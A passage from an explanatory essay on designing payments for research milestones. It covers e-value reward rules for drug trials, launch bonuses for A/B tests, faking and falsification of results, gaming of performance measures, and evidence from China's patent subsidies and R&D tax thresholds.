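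These thresholds are probably too high, because the fixed costs include research and development as well as trials. A company deciding whether to start a research programme can still avoid all of these costs, but it can hardly know yet whether the drug will work. By the time it knows that a compound has failed, it has already spent the research money, so only the cost of the trials can deter it from testing the compound. If trials cost $50 million and revenue would be $5 billion, the critical threshold is 1%. Hossain and colleagues answer a related worry about blockbusters by arguing that an ineffective drug would rarely earn so much, because doctors and regulators would discover after approval that it didn't work.

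### Rewards that follow the evidence

So far a drug has either passed or failed. A payer can also let the reward depend on how strong the result is. Let f(z) be the reward after a result z. A company with a useless drug has no reason to enter if its expected reward is no more than its cost:

E₀[f(z)] ≤ C, or equivalently E₀[f(z)/C] ≤ 1,

where E₀ is the average over the results a useless drug would produce. Statisticians call a nonnegative score whose average is at most one when the project is worthless an e-value. Bates and colleagues' rule is therefore that the reward must not exceed the trial's cost multiplied by an e-value. If a result has an e-value of 30, a company that spent $10 million may earn up to $300 million.

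The likelihood ratio is an e-value. If a result z has probability p₁(z) with a useful drug and p₀(z) with a useless one, the ratio is p₁(z)/p₀(z), and its average for a useless drug is

Σ p₀(z) × p₁(z)/p₀(z) = Σ p₁(z) = 1,

because the probabilities of all possible results add up to one. In the opening example, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16 and a failure has one of 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. The foundation could pay $160 million for a pass and $2.1 million for a failure, and a company with a useless drug would expect to get back exactly the $10 million it spent.

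A company with a useful drug would prefer $200 million for a pass and nothing for a failure. That schedule is also an e-value times the cost, but it gives the company an expected $160 million instead of $128 million. Bates and colleagues suggest letting companies propose any schedule that satisfies the rule. They prove that a company will then choose an all-or-nothing reward, as large as its market allows, based on the Neyman–Pearson test. The payer does not need to know the size of the market, because a company that expects to earn more will choose a stricter test.

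The rule suits a payer who has no idea how many applicants have useless drugs. If nearly all of them do, the payer loses money on any schedule that lets those applicants profit, while a schedule that keeps them out costs it nothing. Bates and colleagues prove that schedules built from e-values, and no others, give the payer the best worst-case result. The limit need not hold back good drugs, because the likelihood ratio for a drug that works tends to grow exponentially with the number of patients. If a drug improves the measure by a fifth of a standard deviation, the ratio is typically about 7 after 100 patients and about 400 after 300.

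#### Paying while the trial is still running

A company can watch a long trial's results as they come in and stop when they look good. If it checked an ordinary significance test after every patient, it could pass by chance far more often than the test's nominal error rate. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the rule to this case. Its contracts use an e-process, a running score that remains an e-value whenever the company stops.

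The foundation can then set milestones along the score. A useless drug's score has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a, so a payment of r at that level costs at most r/a on average. If the foundation pays r₁ when the score first reaches a₁, r₂ when it reaches a₂, and so on, a company with a useless drug cannot profit as long as

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C.

With an entry cost of $10 million, the foundation could pay $4 million when the score reaches 2, another $20 million at 10 and another $600 million at 100. For a useless drug, the foundation would pay at most $2 million, $2 million and $6 million on average for these milestones, which adds up to the full $10 million budget. The company keeps each payment even if the score later falls.

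Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays the whole cost when it enters. In a real trial, much of the cost comes with each new patient. A company with a useless drug could then get lucky, collect the early payment, and leave before spending its $10 million. The foundation would therefore need to keep early payments small or require a deposit.

#### Claims about the drug

To calculate a likelihood ratio, someone has to specify how large an effect a useful drug would have. The company is best placed to know, but Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows that it has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the result follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the company claims an effect of m. Its expected reward is the cost of the trial multiplied by

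exp(mμ/σ²),

which rises with m for any drug that works at all. If μ and σ are both 1, an honest claim gives an expected reward of 2.7 times the cost, and a claim of 3 gives 20 times. Most of that comes from rare, enormous payments, so a cautious company would presumably exaggerate less.

If the company also reports how noisy the measurement is, even the protection against useless drugs fails. When the true variance is 1, a company that reports a variance of 0.5 and claims an effect of 1 can expect to receive 2.7 times its cost from a drug that does nothing. The payer must therefore make sure that each reward is an e-value at every possible noise level, not just the reported one.

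Ramdas constructs rewards that meet this condition and also make an honest claim the company's best choice. One pays more the closer the result falls to the claimed effect and less the closer it falls to zero. The company then does best by claiming the true effect, however noisy the measurement is, and it does not need to know the noise level. The proof assumes that the company cares only about its average payment and cannot tamper with the data.

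A foundation can also learn how much a company doubts its drug by offering a menu of contracts. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how to match each company with the test that suits its doubts. For example, the foundation could offer $50 million for passing either test and charge a fee of $10 million for the lenient test or $4 million for the strict one, which has a 0.5% error rate. A company that sees a 30% chance that its drug doesn't work expects to gain $18.8 million from the lenient test and $12.3 million from the strict one. A company that puts that chance at 80% expects to gain nothing from the lenient test and $0.8 million from the strict one. Each company therefore picks the test the foundation would have chosen for it, and the foundation doesn't have to ask about the company's beliefs.

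### Bonuses for launched features

Software companies face the same problem with their own staff. When an engineer builds a new feature, the company runs an A/B test, showing the feature to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. It launches the feature if the main measure improves by a statistically significant amount. If launches bring bonuses or promotion, the engineer may find even a weak feature worth testing. In *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the engineer's pay should come from a launch bonus and how much from a share of the feature's eventual value.

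In their model, a feature has a default value θ₀ with probability 1 − p and an alternative value θ₁ with probability p. Both sides know θ₀ and p, but only the engineer knows θ₁. A test costs the engineer c in effort and the company κ in resources. It measures the feature's true value with an error that follows a bell curve, and the company launches the feature if the measurement exceeds a fixed threshold. After a launch, the engineer receives

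β + max(αθ, −r),

where β is the launch bonus, α the engineer's share of the feature's value θ, and r the most the company can charge for a harmful feature. Without a launch the engineer gets nothing.

The company has to set α and β without knowing θ₁. Liu and colleagues look for the contract that guarantees the company the largest fraction of the profit it could have earned if it had known θ₁, whatever θ₁ is. To guarantee any positive fraction, the contract must lead the engineer to run every test with a positive expected surplus and no test with a negative one.

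#### Why noise and limited liability do damage together

If the engineer could bear losses in full, a share of the value would be enough. Let S be the expected surplus from a test, which is the expected value of what the company launches minus both sides' costs. Suppose the company pays no bonus and sets the engineer's share of the value equal to the engineer's share of the costs, α = c/(c + κ). The engineer then expects

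α(S + c + κ) − c = αS,

and so gains exactly when the test is worth running. The company keeps a fraction κ/(c + κ) of the surplus.

A value share would also be enough if the test had no noise. The company would launch only features that really were better than the threshold, so the engineer would never owe anything for a harmful one, and the limit on liability would not matter.

With both noise and limited liability, some harmful features pass the test and the engineer does not pay a full share of the damage. Suppose a test costs the engineer $10,000 and the company $30,000, so the engineer's share is 25%. A feature is equally likely to earn $150,000 or to cost the company $1 million, and it passes 60% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Before the cost of the test, the expected value of testing the feature is $45,000 − $25,000 = $20,000, which is half of what the test costs.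 An engineer who bore a quarter of all losses would expect to lose $5,000 and would not run the test. But if the company can charge no more than $10,000 for a harmful launch, the engineer expects to gain $1,000 and runs the test, while the company expects to lose $21,000.

#### Which contract gives the best guarantee

| Default value of the feature | Limit on liability | Contract with the best guarantee |
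|---|---|---|
| Zero, or fairly low | Any | Launch bonus alone |
| High, but too low to justify a test by itself | Any | Launch bonus or value share, depending on the figures |
| High enough to justify a test by itself | Tight | No contract guarantees a positive fraction |
| High enough to justify a test by itself | Intermediate | Both together, if any guarantee is possible |
| High enough to justify a test by itself | Loose | Value share alone, if any guarantee is possible |

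Better features pass more often, so a launch bonus favours them even though the amount is fixed. This helps explain the first row, which is the surprising one because a launch bonus appears to reward luck. A value share favours better features twice, through a higher chance of payment and a larger payment, which leaves the company with less of the surplus. In the paper's illustrations, where the default is zero and the engineer bears 15% of the costs, a value share guarantees the company 85% of the surplus and a launch bonus guarantees it about 91.5%.

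This bonus also satisfies Bates and colleagues' rule. If a test costs $75,000 in all, the engineer's share is $11,250 and the bonus is about $29,000. A worthless feature passes 2.5% of the time, so testing one would earn the engineer only about $730 in bonuses on average. The danger comes when the bonus is worth more than 40 times what a test costs the engineer. This might happen if a promotion depended on launches and a test took an afternoon to set up.

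The limit on liability matters when the default value is high enough to justify a test. Testing is then worthwhile if the alternative is good, or so bad that the test would almost certainly catch it. It is wasteful only when the feature may be moderately harmful, because the test misses such features more often. To discourage only these wasteful tests, the engineer's pay has to fall as the harm increases. A tight limit prevents this because the engineer owes the same amount for every moderately harmful launch.

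The sums at stake in this case may be small, however. The dollar example above made harmful launches far more common than they are in the model, where the company launches only features that measure about two standard errors above zero. Calculated from the paper's own numbers, the loss from the most wasteful test would be about 0.01% of the test's cost. A contract that guarantees the company no fraction of the surplus can therefore still cost it almost nothing. The loss would be greater if the test missed harm that appeared later, such as users slowly leaving, but Liu and colleagues assume that the test measures long-run value without bias.

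They deal with the small sums by asking for a guarantee only on tests whose surplus exceeds some minimum, provided the company never expects a loss on any test the engineer runs. In the high-default case, every best contract then includes a launch bonus whenever a positive guarantee is possible. If the minimum is high enough, a contract with only the launch bonus is best.

The case for a bonus alone weakens again when the company knows less. Suppose the engineer privately knows a range of possible values for the feature, and the company knows only that the feature is harmless with at least some probability. Then no contract of this type gives a positive guarantee across all tests. With a high enough minimum surplus, the best contract combines a bonus and a share. A bonus alone fails because some features usually do harm but are occasionally very valuable. The test rejects most of them, so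 they may launch less often than a feature that does nothing, in which case a bonus small enough to discourage the useless feature also discourages them.

Liu and colleagues consider only affine contracts, which pay a fixed bonus plus a constant share of the value. This excludes a bonus paid only if the feature still looks good a year later, a reward for reporting that a feature failed, and a menu of contracts from which engineers choose. Their simulations suggest that more complicated contracts in which pay never falls as value rises would do only slightly better. The fixed launch threshold seems the more serious restriction, because it rules out Bates and colleagues' recommendation to demand stronger evidence where the reward is larger. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that companies set one threshold for the whole testing platform, but a company redesigning its bonuses could presumably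 change the threshold too.

### How often useless projects reach the test

If expensive trials deter weak projects, companies should be selective about which drugs they test in them. In *P-hacking in clinical trials* (2020), Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani looked for this selection in results from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They compared phase II trials, which give early evidence that a drug works, with the larger phase III trials that companies usually need for approval. A higher proportion of phase III results were statistically significant. By linking trials of the same drug, they found that good phase II results made a company more likely to continue to phase III. For large companies, this selection explained almost all of the difference between the phases.

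For small companies, part of the difference remained unexplained. Their phase III results also became suddenly more common just past the 5% significance threshold, possibly because some of them reported selectively. Under the theory, problems are more likely at a small company with one compound, because it has more to gain from a pass and less reputation to lose. But we cannot tell from this pattern what any company believed about its drug before the trial.

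Online tests are much cheaper, and many of the ideas they test appear to be useless. Ron Berman and Christophe Van den Bulte analysed 2,766 experiments from a commercial platform in *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2022). They estimated that about 70% of the effects tested were truly zero, and that between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. With 70% of effects at zero, about 10% of the results significant at that level would still be false even if the tests never missed a real effect.

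Liu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a default value of zero is realistic. The study does not show that anyone was bluffing, since the people who ran the experiments may not have known which changes would work. If they did not, changing the bonus would not remove the useless ideas, and the company would do better to retest its apparent successes before relying on them.

### Picking the top score

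A foundation might test a hundred compounds and pay for the one with the highest score. This can go wrong even if the companies know nothing about their compounds, because the highest score may come from an unusually large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this problem in a model where the score is the true value plus an error that does not depend on that value.

Suppose a useful compound has a true value of 1 and a useless one has 0. The table shows how many times more likely the useful compound is than the useless one to reach a given score under three kinds of error. In the last column, the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to x^−2.5.

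| Score reached | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 or more | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 or more | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

If errors follow a bell curve, the tails are thin, so a very high score is overwhelming evidence that the compound is useful, just as a very low one was overwhelming evidence of idleness in Mirrlees's example. The payer can safely pick the top score. With exponential errors, scores beyond some point add no further evidence, so selecting for higher ones neither helps nor hurts. Power-law errors have fat tails, so an error of 10 is nearly as common as an error of 9, and a very high score is evidence of little except a large error.

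El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in the fat-tailed case, when true values lie within fixed limits, the score and the true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers. In their simulation, the average value of the selected projects rises at first as the payer becomes more selective, then drops sharply towards the average of all the projects, which is what the payer would get by choosing without testing. As a rough guide, they suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between score and value, selecting less than about the top half may already be counterproductive, and with a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%.

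Selection can do worse than a random choice only if the size of the errors depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have the fattest tails for the worst projects, and the average value of the top scorers falls without limit. But if true values have fatter tails than the errors, as they might when a few discoveries are worth thousands of times more than the rest, the top score is an excellent guide to true value.

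An average over several hundred patients usually has an error close to a bell curve, so a well-run trial should belong in the first column. But rare clerical errors can change that, just as they can undermine Mirrlees's punishments. Suppose one trial in a thousand scores above 5 by mistake, regardless of the compound's worth. Such a score is then only 1.03 times as likely from a useful compound as from a useless one, instead of 110 times. A foundation that pays for the best of a hundred compounds should therefore check the winner's records, and preferably repeat the trial, before it pays.

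## When the agent can meet the milestone without the discovery

A useless compound can pass a trial by luck, but the company can also fake the result, for example by dropping the patients who got worse from its data. Suppose an honest trial costs c and passes with probability p, while a faked trial costs k and passes with probability f. If the bonus for passing is b, the company prefers honesty to faking only if

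b(p − f) ≥ c − k.

The left-hand side is the extra bonus that honest work earns on average, and the right-hand side is the extra cost of honest work.

Suppose an honest trial costs $1 million and passes half the time, while faking costs $0.2 million and passes 90% of the time. The condition becomes −0.4b ≥ 0.8, which no bonus can satisfy. With a bonus of $2 million, an honest company breaks even and a dishonest one makes $1.6 million. With a bonus of $10 million, the honest company makes $4 million and the dishonest one $8.8 million. A foundation that raised the bonus after disappointing results would make faking more attractive relative to an honest trial.

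The table shows which bonuses work against other kinds of faking. The company needs at least $2 million to run an honest trial.

| Cost of faking | Chance that a fake passes | Bonuses that keep the company honest |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 90% | None |
| $0.2 million | 50% | None |
| $0.2 million | 30% | $4 million or more |
| $2 million | 90% | $2 million to $2.5 million |

When fakes pass 30% of the time, the foundation has to pay twice the bonus it would need if faking were impossible. This costs it an extra $1 million on average, even though the company never fakes anything. When faking is expensive but usually works, a bonus above $2.5 million leads an otherwise honest company to start faking.

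In this example an idle company never passes, so a pass proves the company wasn't idle. But under the original figures, a company that fakes is 1.8 times as likely to pass as an honest one. Audits and secret tests can make faking more expensive or less effective, but a payer who has neither can still change which successes it pays for.

### Paying for later successes

*The importance of being honest* (Klein, 2016) models an agent investigating a hypothesis, such as a company testing whether a compound works. If the compound works, honest experiments produce successes at random, at an average rate of λ₁ a year; otherwise they produce none. The company can also fake successes at a rate of λ₀ a year, whether or not the compound works, or do nothing and save the effort. The foundation sees each success but cannot tell how the company got it. It values only the first honest success, which proves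 that the compound works.

A bonus for the first success may keep the company honest for a while. Suppose λ₁ is 2, λ₀ is 0.8, and the compound has a 50% chance of working. The company can then expect 1 success a year from honest work and 0.8 from faking. But the longer it goes without a success, the more it doubts the compound. After less than three months, it puts the chance at 40%, which makes the two rates equal. From then on, no bonus for the first success can keep it honest.

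Klein's solution is to pay nothing for the first success and a large prize for several more soon afterwards. A company with an honest first success knows that its compound works, so it can expect others. A company that faked its first success still has all its old doubts. Let w be the average value of the prize to a company that knows its compound works, and let q be the probability that a company without an honest success gives its own compound. If the foundation asks for enough further successes, the best a company can do after a fake is to switch to honest work and hope. The prize is then worth only about qw to it. The rates at which the company earns expected reward are therefore

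honest work: qλ₁ × w
faking: λ₀ × qw.

With a later prize, the factor q, which reflects the company's doubt, reduces the rewards for honest work and faking by the same proportion, so honest work pays better whenever λ₁ is greater than λ₀, however pessimistic the company has become. If q is 30%, an immediate bonus of $10 million pays $6 million a year for honest work and $8 million for faking. A later prize with the same average value to an honest discoverer still pays $6 million a year for honest work, but only $2.4 million for faking.

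The foundation has to require enough successes that a company cannot keep faking them. The table shows how the prize grows with the number required.

| Further successes required within a year | Chance with honest work on a compound that works | Chance with continued faking | Prize worth $10 million on average to an honest discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 55% | $11.6 million |
| 3 | 32% | 4.7% | $31 million |
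| 5 | 5.3% | 0.14% | $190 million |

Requiring one further success would not deter a company from faking if it gives its compound only a 10% chance. The company would earn $2 million a year from honest work and about $5.1 million from faking every success. If the foundation required three further successes, faking every success would earn only about $1.2 million.

In Klein's model, this protection costs the payer nothing extra on average. The best contract makes faking worth less to the agent than idling, so the payer only has to compensate the agent for not idling, as it would if faking were impossible. Paying a second laboratory to check the first success would not be worthwhile.

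However, if fakes arrive at least as fast as honest successes on a true hypothesis, no payment scheme can keep the agent honest. The agent could fake part of the time and rest otherwise, producing the same pattern of successes as an honest agent while working less. Klein concludes that a payer cannot use such contracts for research that rarely produces successes even when the idea is right.

The free protection also depends on the strong assumptions that neither side minds risk, the payer can afford enormous prizes, and faking takes as much effort as honest work. Klein notes that the result fails if faking takes much less effort, as it does in the opening example.

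Suppose the 50% pass rate in that example reflects only doubt about the compound, and a compound that works passes every honest trial. The foundation pays nothing until the company has passed ten more trials, each of which again costs $1 million to run honestly or $0.2 million to fake. A prize of $25 million is just enough to make running every trial honestly more profitable than faking all eleven. The foundation then pays $12.5 million on average, compared with $1 million if nobody could fake. Of the extra $11.5 million, $5 million covers the repeat trials and $6.5 million is rent. If a compound that works passed only 85% of honest trials, no number of repeats would help, because fakes would still pass more often and cost less.

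Klein uses the contract to explore what is theoretically possible, and compares it to professional sport, where the most lucrative contracts tend to go to athletes with many past successes. A funder could adopt a milder version by holding back most of the payment until the compound passes a second trial in new patients.

### The price of a fake

When the measure is a number, the company can exaggerate by a little or a lot. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal contracts under costly state falsification*, consider a contract between a risk-averse person with an uncertain income and a partner who does not mind risk. Both can see the income, but the first can falsify it at a cost. For many kinds of cost, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify is flat up to some income level, then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income.

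A milestone contract pays nothing until the result reaches a threshold, and then it pays the full amount. Suppose the foundation pays $50 million if patients' breathing improves by 10 percentage points, and the company can fake each point for $2 million. A company with a useless compound spends $20 million faking all 10 points and keeps $30 million. A company with 6 points of real improvement spends $8 million faking the other 4 and keeps $42 million. Each real point is therefore worth only $2 million to the company, the cost of faking it.

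Lauzier (2024), in *Insurance design and arson-type risks*, gives a simple proof that a payer should remove this temptation if each unit of faking costs the same. His example is a cyclist who takes a sledgehammer to his damaged bicycle before filing an insurance claim. The payer can replace any contract that leads to faking with one that pays what the agent would have kept after the cost of faking. In the drug example, this contract pays $30 million for no improvement and $2 million more for each real point, up to $50 million. Each compound earns the company the same profit as before, so the company has the same reason to do research and no reason to fake. The foundation saves the cost of faking, which is up to $20 million.

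The new contract also shows that the old one was worth $30 million to a company with a useless compound. The foundation could stop paying the $30 million and keep the $2 million a point. But it cannot reward real progress at a higher rate without making faking worthwhile, unless it can make faking more expensive.

Lauzier's proof does not cover cases where small lies are nearly free. He contrasts his result with a 1998 model by Keith Crocker and John Morgan, in which policyholders can exaggerate their losses and the insurer cannot check. The best contract in that model always leads to some exaggeration.

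Suppose a company must spend z² million dollars to exaggerate its improvement by z points. If the foundation pays $4 million a point, every company exaggerates by 2 points, which costs it $4 million and brings in $8 million. The foundation can expect this and subtract 2 points from each report, so it still learns the true results. It could stop the exaggeration only by paying nothing for improvement, because a very small exaggeration costs almost nothing. A rate of $2 million a point would cut the exaggeration to 1 point and its cost to $1 million, but it would also halve the reward for real progress. Lacker and Weinberg likewise find that the best contract may require some falsification, though never at the highest results.

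Regulators often have less flexibility than this, because they can only approve or reject. *Test Design Under Falsification*, by Perez-Richet and Skreta, finds that the best test for the decision-maker may lead applicants to falsify their results, possibly at great expense. Suppose approval is worth $50 million, a fake point again costs $2 million, and the regulator wants only compounds with at least 10 points of real improvement. If it sets the bar at 10, even a company with a useless compound will fake enough points to pass. If it sets the bar at 35, companies will fake up to 25 points, so only those with at least 10 real points will pass. A company with 20 real points then has to spend $30 million to fake another 15.

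A foundation could get the same result without the waste by paying $2 million for each real point above 10. Both solutions require the payer to know how much it costs to fake a point. If a company could fake points for $1 million each, it would reach the 35-point threshold with a useless compound and make $15 million.

### Learning to game a measure

In the models so far, the company knows from the start how to fake a result. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) studies workers who have to find out how. In its model, a job has two tasks, and a worker must do both to be sure of a good result. The firm uses a performance measure that is more sensitive to one of the tasks, but at first nobody knows which. A worker who skips one task and still scores well learns that the measure is more sensitive to the other.

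A worker who skips a task and gets away with it learns which task affects the measure, which makes it easier to cut corners again. Suppose a worker who does only that task escapes detection 80% of the time, and one who does only the other task always gets caught. A worker who chooses at random which task to skip has a 40% chance of getting away with it. After one success, the chance is 80% on every later attempt. The reward for the first attempt therefore includes the value of what the worker might learn from it.

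The firm can make this knowledge worthless by replacing the measure, at some cost. Whether it should depends on how much the two sides value their future together. If they value it highly, the threat of losing the job is enough to stop the worker from gaming the measure, and the firm can keep the same measure forever. If they value it very little, nothing the firm can credibly offer will get both tasks done. In between, if replacement is cheap enough, the firm should replace the measure at random, with the same probability at the end of every period. If that probability is one in three each year, a worker who has learned to game the measure can expect to use the knowledge for only two more years, even if never caught.

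Changing the measure with a constant probability avoids creating a safe time to start gaming it. If changes were frequent at the start and then stopped, the prospect of an end to the disruption would matter more to an honest worker than to one who cuts corners and may soon be caught. But once the changes stopped, a worker who learned how to game the measure could do so indefinitely.

When workers learn to game a measure mainly by doing the job, the firm should keep the measure for a fixed number of periods and then replace it, accepting that some workers may game it towards the end. Li and colleagues compare this with the US Department of Labor's treatment of job training centres. In the 1980s, the centres learned to time trainees' graduation dates to make their results look better, and they diverted resources from training to do it. The department repeatedly changed the rules about when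 it recorded whether a trainee had a job.

Companies also change measures that nobody appears to be gaming. From the 1970s, General Electric overhauled its evaluation system from time to time to emphasise different goals, such as profitability or quality control. Li and colleagues see a parallel with their random replacements, though the company's reasons were different.

In the model, the firm is free to change the measures because bonuses are discretionary and no court can verify the measures. A foundation that has signed a milestone contract does not have that freedom, but it could still change the test between rounds of funding if it announces the new test before the companies start work. The Board of Longitude failed to give Harrison that notice.

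### China's patent subsidies

A patent is a tempting milestone because a public office decides whether to grant it. The examiner checks that an invention is new and not obvious, but does not ask whether anyone will use it. Starting in 1999, Chinese provinces and cities subsidised patents, some by refunding fees and others by paying a reward when the office granted the patent.

In *Patent Statistics: A Good Indicator for Innovation in China?* (2015), Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated that the subsidies had raised the number of patents by more than 30%. They also measured each patent's breadth by counting the nouns in its claims, which define what the owner can stop others from making. A claim to an inhaler covers more products than a claim to an inhaler with a spring, a valve and a plastic cap, so more nouns usually mean a narrower claim. They found that rewards for granted patents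 encouraged narrower claims, which are easier to get past an examiner but protect less.

This is a milder problem than faking, because a narrow patent may still cover a real invention. Dang and Motohashi also found that companies with more patents still tended to spend more on research and have better financial results. Patent counts were therefore still somewhat useful as a measure of innovation, though the subsidies had made them less so.

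Many of the patents never led to a product. In a 2022 survey by China's patent office, companies had put 48.1% of their invention patents into production and universities only 3.9%. Subsidies cannot explain this whole gap, since universities do not usually manufacture anything, but the gap shows that a patent count may be a poor measure of later use.

In January 2021 the patent office told local governments to end all subsidies for patent applications by that June and to phase out those for granted patents by 2025. It also told them to put quality ahead of numbers.

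### China's tax threshold for research spending

China has also rewarded companies for what they spend on research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies the InnoCom programme, which taxes the profits of high-technology firms at 15% instead of the standard 25% if their research spending exceeds a set share of sales. The threshold was 5% for every firm until a 2008 reform set it at 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones.

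A firm just below the threshold can save much more in tax than it spends to reach it. Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profits of about 100 million yuan and research spending of 2.9% of sales. If it spends another 1 million yuan on research, it reaches 3% and saves about 10 million yuan in tax.

Using tax records, Chen and colleagues found that an unusually large number of firms in 2011 reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their size. There was no similar cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms did not cluster at the threshold, since they already paid low tax rates and had little reason to join the programme. They began to cluster at 3% after the reform took away their special rates.

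Chen and colleagues compared the actual pattern with a smooth curve fitted to firms further from the threshold to estimate how much the programme had raised reported research spending. Among firms near the threshold in 2011, the increase was about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones. Half of the large firms within reach of the threshold stayed below it, as did 80% of the small ones. Firms also had to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-technology products and pass a special audit, which may have deterred some.

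Some of the increase came from relabeling other expenses as research. Firms could do this because Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, together with items such as office salaries and business travel. Among large firms, other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales at the threshold, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The drops were even larger among small and medium firms. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms had also understated their sales to raise the research share. Sales are harder to misreport because customers and suppliers report the same transactions for value-added tax.

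The drop could have causes other than firms relabelling expenses. The firms that chose to cross the threshold may have differed from the others, and some may really have moved money from administration to research or begun to count their research more carefully. To separate relabelling from these other explanations, Chen and colleagues fitted a model in which firms differ in productivity and in the cost of expanding research. They estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled.

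This is a share of all reported spending, including research that firms would have done without the tax cut, so the relabelled share of the increase is presumably higher. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real research would raise a firm's productivity by 9%, and a separate analysis found that the programme had increased productivity among firms near the threshold. They also argue that research in China had seemed to bring such low returns because earlier studies counted the relabelled expenses as research.

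Lauzier's argument suggests that a government should avoid this kind of jump in rewards, because it gives firms just below the threshold a strong reason to cheat. Chen and colleagues find that a jump can still work better than a tax credit on every yuan of research. With a threshold, tax inspectors can concentrate on the few firms that apply instead of the many that would claim a general credit, which makes relabelling harder. If relabelling is already difficult, the credit works better. A bigger tax cut or a lower threshold attracts less productive firms with more reason to relabel.

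Whether the programme was worth its cost depends on how much other firms learn from the research. Chen and colleagues calculate that it breaks even if doubling the average firm's research raises other firms' productivity by 6.9%. They note that studies often find larger effects.

Evidence from Britain also suggests that paying for research spending can produce real research. In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied a change in the size limit for a more generous research tax break, comparing firms just below the new limit with firms just above it. The firms that qualified spent more on research and produced more patents, with no evidence that the quality of their inventions had fallen. Because the tax break did not pay for patents, the increase in patents suggests that these firms were not merely relabelling other expenses,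 such as travel, as research.

In Canada, Ajay Agrawal, Carlos Rosell and Timothy Simcoe found that small firms raised their research spending by 17% on average after a 2004 reform gave them a larger tax credit. Spending on research contractors responded more strongly than spending on the firms' own researchers' wages. They attribute this difference to the cost of expanding a firm's own research. It also makes relabelling a less likely explanation for the increase, because a firm can reclassify an employee's time more easily than an outside laboratory's invoice.

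## When payment should come: milestones in projects of uncertain length

A tax credit rewards research spending in the year it happens, whatever the outcome, while a milestone contract pays only after a result. An early result can mislead the payer, because new approaches often fail before they work. Manso modeled this problem with an agent who works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the agent can idle, use a known method, or try a new method with an unknown chance of success. The new method is less likely than the known one to work at the first attempt. If it works, it becomes the better choice, and if it fails, the agent can go back to the known method.

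### Exploring or repeating what works

Suppose the foundation asks a company to improve its compound in two rounds of work. The known method succeeds in half of all rounds. The new method has a 45% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds in 90% of rounds. Otherwise it never succeeds.

A company that tries the new method therefore has a 40.5% chance of success in the first round. If it succeeds, it knows the method is good and uses it again. If it fails, the chance that the method is good drops below 8%, so the company goes back to the known method. This plan, which we can call exploring, produces an average of 1.067 successes, compared with an average of one from using the known method twice.

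The table also includes a company that idles in the first round and then uses the known method. An idle company succeeds 10% of the time.

| Results of the two rounds | Exploring | Known method twice | Idling, then known method | Exploring ÷ known method | Exploring ÷ idling first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 36.45% | 25% | 5% | 1.46 | 7.29 |
| Success, failure | 4.05% | 25% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.81 |
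| Failure, success | 29.75% | 25% | 45% | 1.19 | 0.66 |
| Failure, failure | 29.75% | 25% | 45% | 1.19 | 0.66 |

The last two columns are likelihood ratios, which determine where a bonus gives the most incentive for its cost. A success followed by a failure is the strongest evidence against exploring. An explorer whose first attempt works has a good method and rarely fails with it, so this pattern usually comes from the known method. An early failure does not count against exploring, because explorers fail in the first round slightly more often than companies that use the known method. Payment should therefore depend on the order of the results as well as their number, with a company that fails and then succeeds earning more than one that succeeds and then fails.

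Paying for an early failure would reward idle companies most, because they fail most often. A payment of $1 million for failing in the first round would be worth $595,000 on average to an explorer, $500,000 to a company using the known method and $900,000 to an idle one. If exploring and the known method were the only options, the foundation could safely pay something for an early failure, because the payment would make exploring the more attractive of the two.

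To see what the best contract looks like, suppose a round of work costs the company $1 million with the known method and $1.2 million with the new one, and each success is worth $10 million to the foundation. After an early failure, the company needs a bonus of $2.5 million to keep working, because work raises its chance of success by 40 percentage points and costs $1 million. The bonus w for two successes must then make exploring at least as attractive as idling in the first round. In millions of dollars, the company is indifferent when

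0.3645w + 0.2975 × 2.5 − 2.281 = 0.05w + 0.45 × 2.5 − 1,

where 2.281 is the average cost of exploring. This gives a bonus of $5.29 million for two successes. The foundation pays nothing for the other two patterns, and its average payment is $2.67 million.

An equal bonus for every success would work much less well. At $2.5 million per success, the company would be willing to work but would use the known method. The foundation would have to offer $4.19 million per success to get the company to explore, and would then pay $4.48 million on average.

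In this example, the foundation tolerates early failure but does not reward it. Manso shows that rewarding it can be worthwhile when the known method is very reliable. Suppose the known method succeeds 70% of the time, and the new method has a 58% chance of always working and otherwise never works. Early failure is then 1.4 times as likely from a company trying the new method as from one using the known method, while two successes are only 1.18 times as likely. If the new method also costs at least about a third more than the known one, the best contract pays for early failure. It must also raise the bonus for two successes, to stop the company from idling and collecting the payment for failure.

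These results depend on each round having only two possible outcomes. If the new method could produce an early result far better than anything the known method could achieve, that result would be good evidence of exploration, and the foundation might pay for it at once. Manso expects such early successes to be too rare for these payments to replace tolerance for failure.

### Commitment and the threat of dismissal

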